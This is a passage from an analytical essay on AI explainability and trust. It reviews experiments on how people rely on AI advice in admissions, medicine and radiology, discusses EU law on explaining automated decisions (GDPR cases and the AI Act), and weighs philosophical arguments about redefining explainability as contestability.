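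All the groups were about equally accurate. Recommendations lowered the threshold for saying yes by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. This seems too strong, because the baseline was about 1.16, well above the neutral threshold of 0, so people started out very reluctant to say yes. Still, the experiment shows that people can keep their own standard of evidence when an AI helps them without making a recommendation.

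### Arguing with the tool

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built Deliberative AI, a tool that lets users discuss the points on which they and the AI disagree. They tested it on 153 people who predicted applicants' chances of getting into graduate school. Participants first said how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, should count. They then saw the predictive model's estimates and could argue about them with a language model, which took its facts from the predictive model and its training data.

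The tool could also change its estimates. If A is its estimate for a factor, H is the participant's, S is the strength of the participant's argument and U is the model's uncertainty, the new estimate is

[(1 − U) × A + S × H] / (1 − U + S)

Suppose the tool estimates that good grades add 10 percentage points to an applicant's chances, and the participant estimates that they add 30. If U and S are both 0.5, the tool changes its estimate to 20. Participants generally liked these changes, although 13 of the 48 who used the tool were unsure why or how the changes happened.

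Ma and colleagues compared this with a standard tool that showed its prediction and an explanation after participants had made their own prediction.

| | Deliberative AI | Standard explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, on a scale of 1 to 7** | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| **Accuracy** | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| **Overreliance** | 47% | 65% |
| **Failure to use correct advice** | 32% | 29% |
| **Median time per decision** | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

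All these differences are statistically significant except the one in failure to use correct advice. People without any AI took 23 seconds. People using Deliberative AI tended to be more accurate than those working alone, but this difference wasn't significant, and they were less satisfied.

The lower trust was probably a good thing. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose four hard cases, and the model was right about only half of them. They measured trust by asking whether the model could be relied on for decision support, so participants who trusted it less had a more accurate view of it. Fifteen of the 48 participants also noticed in discussion that the model favoured American applicants over Asian ones, a hidden fault that someone with an unquestioning attitude would miss. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a tool that was usually right.

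Many organisations would find the extra time hard to accept. A loan officer who handled 50 files a day and spent an extra 203 seconds on each would need almost three more hours each day. A hospital might accept the same 203-second delay for a decision about major surgery.

Each person in these experiments also made only four to 20 decisions. Nguyen's climbers stopped worrying about the rope because they had fallen on it many times, and users might similarly stop questioning a tool's advice after a few hundred uneventful cases.

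### Studies of clinicians

Clinicians may be able to question a tool better than the public can, because they have more knowledge to check it against. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), many clinicians used information from an AI to interpret measurements, assess the patient's state, and form and test treatment plans. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that senior clinicians moved back and forth between a patient's history and the current evidence, while junior clinicians explored much less. With the AI, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among juniors. This pattern fits the idea that people need expertise to question a tool well, but it comes from only eight clinicians and could easily be chance.

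Other studies found little effect on decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), none of the forms of AI support significantly changed the quality of clinicians' decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that hospital staff liked the explanations of an AI's advice on shift plans, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. They also often misread the system's displays of uncertainty.

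Language models can give doctors much fuller reasons, but this hasn't solved the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, which isn't a significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These physicians gained little from a tool that was better at the task than they were, so keeping one's own judgement can also lead to worse results.

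In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, the benefit shrank markedly, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work in which doctors gained more from language models when they had training in AI or used the model as part of a collaborative process. Such training may matter more than a longer explanation.

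### Trusting the doctor and the tool together

Even if doctors stop trusting the tool, patients may still want to trust the result. Ferrario and Loi point out that a patient usually depends on a doctor who uses a tool, not on the tool alone. The patient can therefore trust the doctor and the tool together. The dermatologist who noticed that a model had relied on pixels far from the skin lesion was monitoring the model closely, and so did not fully trust it, but this monitoring is why the patient could trust the diagnosis.

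On this view, the public can trust AI only if the people who use it don't fully trust it. This is consistent because the patient and the doctor trust different things. The patient can trust the doctor and the tool as a pair without question while the doctor keeps questioning the tool, although the doctor still has to do all the checking.

Ferrario and Loi also use this idea to describe how explanations can support trust. An explanation can make the pair more reliable if it helps the doctor see when to doubt the tool. Hospitals can test a tool on thousands of past cases, but they have much less data on how well each doctor works with it. They are unlikely to publish that data, partly because a poor result would harm the doctor's reputation. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest that patients can treat explainability as a rough sign that the pair is reliable. It seems a weak sign, given how often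 people in the experiments ignored explanations or were misled by them.

### Whether doctors can spot the tool's errors

The argument assumes that doctors can tell when the tool is wrong. Ferrario and Loi note that the philosopher Ramón Alvarado doubts this. They claim only that explanations help to the extent that they make doctors better at recognising the tool's errors.

Doctors also have to avoid overruling the tool when it is right. Let e be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of the tool's correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrules. The pair does better than the tool alone only if

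e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a tool is wrong about 50 of 1,000 lesions, and the doctor corrects 25 of those errors. If she wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 errors, and she and the tool together make 44. If she wrongly overrules 4%, she adds 38, and together they make 63, which is more than the 50 the tool would make alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives some idea of the real rates. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

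So even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors, and they departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. At those rates, they would improve on a tool only if it was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. The inexperienced radiologists would improve on it only if it was wrong more than half the time. These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and doctors might overrule a tool less often if they knew it was very accurate. Still, they show that patients can't assume an expert will catch the tool's mistakes.

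The skin lesion is an unusually easy case, because anyone can see that the highlighted pixels are in the wrong place. If the model had highlighted the lesion and still misclassified it, the image would have looked sensible and might even have made the dermatologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce people's tendency to accept wrong outputs and occasionally increase trust in them.

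A hospital could test its doctors by occasionally giving them old cases with known diagnoses, some with a correct output from the tool and some with a wrong one. This would measure both c and w. If the tests showed that doctors made the results worse overall, patients would have more reason to trust the tool alone for those cases, and the hospital could ask doctors to step in only when they had information about the patient that the tool lacked. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions could audit pairs of doctors and tools, but they ask whether so much control would be compatible with high public trust.

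## What European law asks an explanation to do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the European Union a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the main purpose of this right is to help people contest those decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses more on the people who use AI systems, but most of its rules on explanation don't apply yet.

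### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

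In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU considered whether these rules apply to decision-support tools when a person makes the final decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

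The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, if the score plays a determining role. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would know how it produced the score but would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

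Suppose our bank is in the EU and buys its scores from an agency. The score probably counts as a decision if the bank's loan officers refuse nearly everyone who scores below 70, but probably not if they often depart from it after reading the file. An applicant therefore has stronger rights when the officer trusts the score without question than when the officer examines it. This suits the idea of letting officers trust a tool while applicants contest its results. But an applicant whose officer thought about the score for five minutes and missed an error in it may have no right under Article 22 to contest the refusal.

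The consequences for a bank that calculates its own scores are less clear. Such a bank has the information, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. The dispute would then be about whether the officer's part in the decision was real or a formality.

### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet this information suggested that her credit was very good.

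A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's explanation. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

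The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency could not excuse itself by saying the calculation was complicated. But the Court said it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

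Understanding matters in this ruling because people can't properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The GDPR's concept of explainability is therefore close to contestability, and understanding is a means to it.

The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be true. If the result that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the one it had used, the company had to explain the difference. Good reasons thought of afterwards would not meet this requirement, so justifiability in Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's sense is not enough to satisfy the GDPR.

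The Court's suggestion about different data fits less well with its stated purpose. Counterfactual explanations might satisfy it, but they are usually more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. A company could therefore follow the suggestion and still leave the applicant with nothing to say in an appeal.

Companies also can't refuse an explanation just by calling the model a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Even if the person sees only part of the information, an independent reviewer can compare the company's explanation with the model.

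### Whether people already have a right to stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three of their stronger kinds of evidence: conflicting results from equally good models, errors in the file and new facts. They add that it isn't enough for a company to provide only the usual post hoc explanations. They rely mainly on Article 22 and recital 71, a passage in the regulation's preamble about fair and accurate processing.

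Their case is strongest for errors in the file. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 must let people check that the data about them are correct, and that this helps them use their separate right to have them corrected. An applicant could use these rights to find a car loan the bank had listed twice. The right to see one's own data doesn't depend on whether a computer made the decision, so it applies however much the officer relied on the score.

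The law gives firm but narrower support for submitting new facts. Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view, which Freiesleben and colleagues reasonably take to include submitting evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a letter about a promotion. This right applies only to decisions that count as automated, and it doesn't guarantee that the refusal will be reversed.

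The Court's remark about different data somewhat supports their proposal that applicants test alternative inputs on the model, since the company may have to say what would have changed the result. But this doesn't necessarily mean applicants can choose which changes to test. A company could even cite the remark as a reason to provide nothing more, because the Court said that such information might be sufficient.

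The argument is weakest for disagreement among models. Even if 38 of 100 equally good models would have approved the loan, the company used only one model to refuse it, and the Court's standard covers only what the company actually applied. Under Recital 71, organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that national laws authorising automated decisions must include such duties. But a bank could work to reduce errors without telling applicants how other models would have scored them.

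Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would cost money and might expose company secrets, but reply that the right to contest is meaningless without this evidence, and that a company that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is a good argument that courts should develop the law in this direction, but it doesn't establish the more confident claim in their conclusion that the law already grants access to all these kinds of evidence.

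### What the AI Act expects of users

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. Others fall under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act uses "provider" to mean roughly the developer, and "deployer" to mean the organisation that uses the system.

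Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is the Act's closest requirement to explainability in the standard sense. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, adds that the provider's instructions should give deployers what they need to explain decisions to the people affected.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, as appropriate, to:

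- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, especially when it takes the form of a recommendation
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

This closely resembles the deliberative attitude that Narayanan and Tan describe. Article 14 does not also require trust. One aim of the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", but a system can deserve trust even if the person overseeing it keeps checking. The premise that users are asked both to scrutinise a tool and to trust it is therefore false of these articles. It may still be true of a bank that buys a system to save time and tells its officers to stay alert.

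Article 14 also doesn't guarantee that anyone will question the output, because it only requires the provider to make questioning possible. In the flight experiments described earlier, students knew that their automated aid was fallible and still made errors by following it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that focusing on providers neglects how design and context contribute to overreliance. For example, the developer of a credit model can warn loan officers not to rely on it too much, but the bank decides to give them only five minutes for each file. The paper also finds the duty to enable awareness difficult to enforce.

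### An explanation from the organisation that decides

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure such as roads and electricity. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

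An article published by the research programme AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption argues that this right can be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. Mainly, Article 86 adds coverage of decisions in which a person had real influence. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't help a patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since the right covers only systems listed in Annex III.

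This is closer to answering for a decision than to explaining a model. The bank must say what it did with the score, which the applicant couldn't learn from a SHAP list alone. If the officer simply followed the score, the bank would have to say so to give an honest explanation. The applicant could then cite this as evidence that the score played a determining role, and claim the right to contest the decision under the GDPR.

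By itself, Article 86 offers only an explanation. It doesn't require the deployer to hear an appeal or change the decision. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising other rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This is a sensible reading, since an explanation would be of little use otherwise, but the article doesn't mention challenges.

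### Which rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

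The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank that put a credit model into service before December 2027 and didn't significantly change its design might never have to follow Articles 13, 14 or 86 for that model.

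| Provision | Whom it helps | What it mainly serves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 15** | Decision-subject | Understanding as a means to contest | Applies |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Decision-subject | Contesting automated decisions | Applies |
| **AI Act, Article 13** | Organisation using the system | The user's understanding | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Person overseeing the system | Understanding and questioning | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
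| **AI Act, Article 86** | Decision-subject | An account from the organisation, which may help in contesting | Formally applies, probably with little effect |

People who contest automated decisions currently have more legal support than people who use AI tools to make decisions. The Act's existing duty to train staff is mild. Since the Omnibus, organisations have had to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

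### What experts on regulation think

These laws leave organisations to work out what a good explanation looks like. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation how explainability and contestability relate in the public sector. In online interviews of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards into their own categories and commented on a map of the research literature. Each card named a way of explaining or contesting decisions, such as "Requesting new decisions".

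The interviews included a real case, a model that the French family benefits agency, CAF, uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, nearly half the French population, and the agency picks 100,000 of them for detailed investigation each year. In October 2024, campaign groups accused the system of discriminating against marginalised people. The experts advised both the agency and a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged.

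One distinction that emerged from the interviews was between descriptive explainability, which explains a result, and normative explainability, which justifies it. The French case shows why both matter. CAF's model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula, so the agency could describe it fairly easily. But a claimant could fully understand that description and still not know why a particular characteristic should make an investigation more likely.

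On this reading, the GDPR's right to an explanation is mainly descriptive, because it covers the procedure a company actually applied and not whether that procedure was good. German law comes closer to the normative kind because, as quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, it allows lenders to use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant, according to a recognised statistical method. But the German court that referred the case seriously doubted whether this provision was compatible with the GDPR.

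Schmude and colleagues also distinguish contesting a decision in court from using other channels, and contesting alone from contesting as a group. They note that courts could not cope if everyone brought a case, so much will depend on how agencies handle complaints. The experts saw explanation and contestation as ways to give citizens more power, but warned that neither works if the policy behind the system is flawed. For example, if an agency investigates the wrong people because of its policy, correcting one claimant's file will not protect other claimants.

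## Whether redefinition removes the conflict or changes the subject

The GDPR already treats explanation largely as a means to contest decisions, so redefining explainability is a legal matter as well as a philosophical one. But a critic could accept every detail of the proposals and still object that they avoid the conflict with trust instead of resolving it.

### Changing the subject

The critic's argument has three premises:

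1. The conflict that Narayanan and Tan describe is between trusting a tool and questioning it with the help of explanations.
2. The new definitions are about other things, such as contesting a decision, answering for it or giving good reasons for it.
3. Even if people can trust a tool while doing one of these other things, it doesn't follow that they can trust it while questioning it.

The critic concludes that the original conflict is as unresolved as before.

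Philosophers have argued about this kind of redefinition for decades. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with more exact ones, which he called explication. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) sets out his four requirements for the new concept. It must be able to replace the old one in most cases, have more precise rules of use, help people formulate general laws or theorems, and be simple. Carnap's example is replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, people can define temperature using thermometers, and it appears in simple laws about gases.

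P. F. Strawson objected that redefining a concept doesn't solve philosophical problems about the old one. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder develops the case of warmth, in which a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be wrong, but the plate can't be both warm and cold, so apparently it is neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show who is mistaken. But this doesn't explain why neither Jessica nor Luke seemed wrong about whether the plate was warm.

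Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a microtome, an instrument made for that, isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. But Patrick Maher pointed out that Strawson's philosopher has a question about the ordinary concept, while the bacteriologist never had one about pocketknives.

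Whether a new concept changes the subject therefore depends on the problem people want to solve. Astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto after they found Eris, a more massive object with a fairly similar orbit. They wanted a consistent way to classify objects in space, so their definition didn't need to clear up people's everyday ideas about planets.

Narayanan and Tan's problem is mostly practical too. A bank wants to know what to ask of its loan officers. If it stops asking them to search every explanation for errors, it has withdrawn one of the two conflicting demands and no longer needs to show that anyone could meet both. The critic's third premise is true but doesn't matter to this bank. The bank's reason for wanting the search does matter, because it now has to achieve the same thing another way or give it up.

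Pinder distinguishes replacing a concept from introducing a new one alongside it, and the bank faces a similar choice. If it sets up an appeals process but still expects officers to trust the scores and scrutinise every explanation, the subject hasn't changed and the conflict remains. If it drops the scrutiny, it removes the conflict but can no longer catch errors that only an attentive officer would have noticed, unless it gives that work to someone else.

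### What a new concept has to keep

Carnap intended explication mainly for science and logic. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2016) distinguishes explication, which serves theoretical purposes, from revising concepts for other purposes. Redefining explainability is closer to the work of the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who defends revising concepts to serve legitimate aims such as justice.

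Haslanger thinks concepts help people coordinate their lives, and that we can sometimes improve a concept by asking what it does for us. For generations in the United States, "family" meant a husband, his wife of the same race and her biological children. People now also count families with adopted children, single parents or same-sex parents. According to Haslanger, this doesn't require a new concept, because people still use "family" to organise domestic life, including raising children and passing on property. She accepts that a change can go too far. For example, it is doubtful whether the "war on drugs" is really a war.

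By the same reasoning, a new concept of explainability should keep the moral aims of the old one, namely that mistakes come to light even if nobody complains, that the people affected can respond, and that someone takes responsibility. The organisation's account of how it reached a decision must also be true, because the other aims depend on that. A woman who suspects a bank of discrimination can't respond properly if it invents a different reason for refusing her.

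A new definition of explainability can leave out the familiar aim of getting users to trust and accept a tool. Many organisations want explanations for this purpose, but trust and acceptance are worth having only if the tool deserves them, and test results are better evidence of that than explanations are.

A new concept doesn't have to replace the old one in every context. Pinder notes that a physicist who uses "temperature" at work can still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Similarly, engineers looking for a fault in a credit model still need explainability in the standard sense, even if the bank defines its duties to applicants in terms of appeals.

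Keeping the old word for the new demand is riskier. Haslanger defined women partly by their subordinate position in society to expose an injustice. She used the ordinary word because a new technical term wouldn't have had the same personal and political effect. She later accepted that the definition wrongly excluded some women, and that taking over the ordinary word was more problematic than she had realised. A bank's motive for keeping the word "explainable" is less admirable, since the word reassures customers. If the bank calls its model explainable because applicants can appeal, many applicants will assume that somebody can tell them why they scored 58.

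Ploug and Holm present "effective contestability" as what explainability should mean. It would be clearer to call a model that meets this standard contestable. Because they call it explainable, they have to answer the objection that they have changed the subject. The objection is weaker against Babic and colleagues, who openly defend a different concept, justifiability. Both proposals still have to serve the original aims of explainability.

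### Whether understanding comes back

Another objection is that the new definitions implicitly depend on the old one. People can't contest a decision, judge an account of it or assess its justification unless they understand something about it. If explainability in the standard sense gives them this understanding, organisations still need it, and the conflict with trust returns.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) strongly supports the claim that people need to understand something. She argues that they have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that have power over people and can't realistically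 be avoided. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of these things, because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court.

Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough for self-advocacy. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and usually wouldn't have complained.

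This limits the earlier conclusion that applicants can contest a decision without an explanation. Anyone who finds the same car loan listed twice can see that something is wrong. But a job applicant who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

Vredenburgh argues that such people need an explanation of the rules and the main reasons for them. To plan ahead, they also need to know what generally leads to the result they want. They don't usually need to know the decision-maker's reasons in their own case. She gives the example of an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits while earning nothing in the second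 half, the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Once campaigners had published the method, people could see the mistake and correct it without a detailed account of their own case.

People also don't have to work everything out for themselves, because Vredenburgh would give them free experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns in rejections that people like Behm might each put down to bad luck.

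### The model, the decision and the rules

The objection is less convincing once we ask what people have to understand, and who has to understand it.

| What someone understands | For a refused loan | Who needs to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | How it turns files into scores, and where it tends to go wrong | Analysts who have to find the cause of a faulty score |
| **The decision** | What the file contained, what the score was, what the officer did with it, and what would have changed the result | Applicants who contest a mistake, and reviewers who judge the bank's account of it |
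| **The rules** | Which facts count, where the threshold is, and why | Anyone who assesses the bank's justification, and applicants who object to its criteria |

Contesting a refusal requires some understanding of either the decision or the rules. Answering for it requires understanding the decision, and also the model if a regulator asks why the score was wrong. Justifying it mainly requires understanding the rules, and test results showing how well the model performs. None of these requires the loan officer to understand how the model produced each score before acting on it.

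These kinds of understanding overlap, however. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can understand a model's decision without some understanding of the model. He gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. Similarly, an applicant who reads that debts lowered their score may not know what the model would have done if their debts had been smaller but more recent. Páez doesn't think trying different inputs solves this, because a few trials are a weak basis for conclusions about how the model works.

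He also argues that people can gain this understanding without an explanation in the traditional philosophy of science sense, which requires an explanation to be true. He thinks nobody can give true explanations of an opaque model's individual decisions. But an underground map helps passengers understand the network even though it distorts the distances between stations, because it gets the lines, stations and connections right. A simple model that approximates the bank's model can help in the same way if it is accurate enough and people know where it stops being accurate.

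How accurate an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. An underground map works well for changing trains but isn't accurate enough for digging a tunnel. An approximate model might likewise be good enough to show applicants what the bank generally looks for, but not to establish what caused a particular refusal. A regulator investigating discrimination would need more than the approximate model.

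Vredenburgh also accepts simplified descriptions of complex models, and she is more confident that developers can produce good ones cheaply than the evidence about LIME and SHAP warrants. But when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give them no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. Other philosophers, including Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by the research group MINT, their *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

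Understanding comes back, but mostly among applicants, advisers, analysts and reviewers, so a loan officer can still trust the scores. The officer faces the conflict again only if they also have to explain refusals or hear appeals, as might happen in a small branch.

### Whether the conflict moves to the reviewer

If other people do the questioning, the conflict may simply follow the work:

1. The new definitions let the officer trust the tool only because a reviewer, such as an auditor or appeal officer, questions it.
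2. The reviewer may come to trust the tool as well, especially after many uneventful cases.
3. A reviewer who trusts the tool stops questioning it, so someone has to review the reviewer, and may come to trust the tool in turn.

The second premise is plausible, but it doesn't reproduce the original conflict. Narayanan and Tan's problem was that organisations make two incompatible demands of the same person. Nobody needs to ask an auditor to trust the tool. A complacent auditor is doing the job badly, but could do it well without disobeying any other instruction.

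Reviewers can still become complacent, some more easily than others. Nguyen's climbers stopped worrying about the rope because nothing went wrong. An appeal officer mostly sees disputed decisions, so something often has gone wrong. An auditor who reads files at random may go weeks without finding a mistake, and the bank might have to plant known errors to check that the auditor is still looking. Time pressure also matters, because an appeal officer with 50 appeals to clear in a day has much the same reason to accept the scores as the loan officer had.

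Reviewers also don't have to be perfect. Suppose a fault affects 1% of a bank's 10,000 decisions, and an auditor reads 300 of them at random. An auditor who always recognised the fault would have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. One who recognised it only half the time would still have a 78% chance, and a single discovery could lead the bank to correct all 100. But if the 100 mistakes had nothing in common, the second auditor would find only one or two of them on average, and the rest would go uncorrected.

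A series of imperfect reviewers can be good at catching faults that repeat, as long as they don't all miss the same things. Ten auditors who study the same sensible-looking explanations may all miss that a model takes a few points off every woman's score. Someone who compares men's and women's average scores could find the penalty without reading any explanations.

Courts show that people can hold different attitudes to the same case for a long time. The trial judge questions the witnesses' credibility and, as Babic and colleagues point out, the appeal judge doesn't reassess it from scratch. This saves much work, but similar arrangements can leave gaps. A bank's officers might trust the scores because the audit team tests the model, while the audit team trusts the files because officers check them. If each group thinks the other is looking for duplicate debts, nobody will find them, so the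 bank has to decide who checks what.

The chain of reviewers has to end somewhere, usually with trust in an institution such as a regulator. Babic and colleagues think institutions generally do more to create trust than technical understanding does, but they warn that an institution can abuse that trust or seem more credible than it is. Ending the chain with an institution is reasonable only if outsiders can discover when it fails, for example through published test results or court cases.

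### Keeping explainability and asking for less trust

Organisations could instead leave explainability as it is and stop asking users to trust the tool. A bank, for example, would ask its officers to rely on the scores as far as the model's reliability warrants and to keep reading the explanations critically. Leaving the word "trust" out of its instructions would also avoid the dispute over whether trust is anything more than appropriate reliance.

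This has advantages over redefinition. The word "explainability" keeps its usual meaning. Officers look at approvals as well as refusals, so they may catch an inflated score that no applicant would challenge. They can do so before the decision harms anyone, without relying on applicants to find the bank's mistakes.

But "rely on it as far as its reliability warrants" is a vague instruction. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 files in every 100. Checking a file costs £5 in officer time and catches 30% of the errors, and the officer never overrules a correct score. Checking 100 files then costs £500 and catches three errors, or about £167 per error caught. That is worth paying if an average error costs thousands of pounds, but not if it costs £20. Two organisations with the same model could therefore need very different amounts of checking, so the bank would have to tell its officers how much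 checking it wanted. Páez similarly observes that people with the same information about a tool may reasonably differ in whether they accept its outputs, because their goals and tolerance for risk differ.

A model's reliability can also change. Páez argues that past accuracy alone doesn't justify confidence in a model, since patterns in old data may not hold in new data. A credit model that performed well while interest rates were low might misjudge borrowers after rates rise. This is a reason to keep explanations, because someone who understands which patterns the model uses is more likely to notice when they no longer apply. Changing reliability also makes the officers' task harder, because they have to keep adjusting how much they rely on the model.

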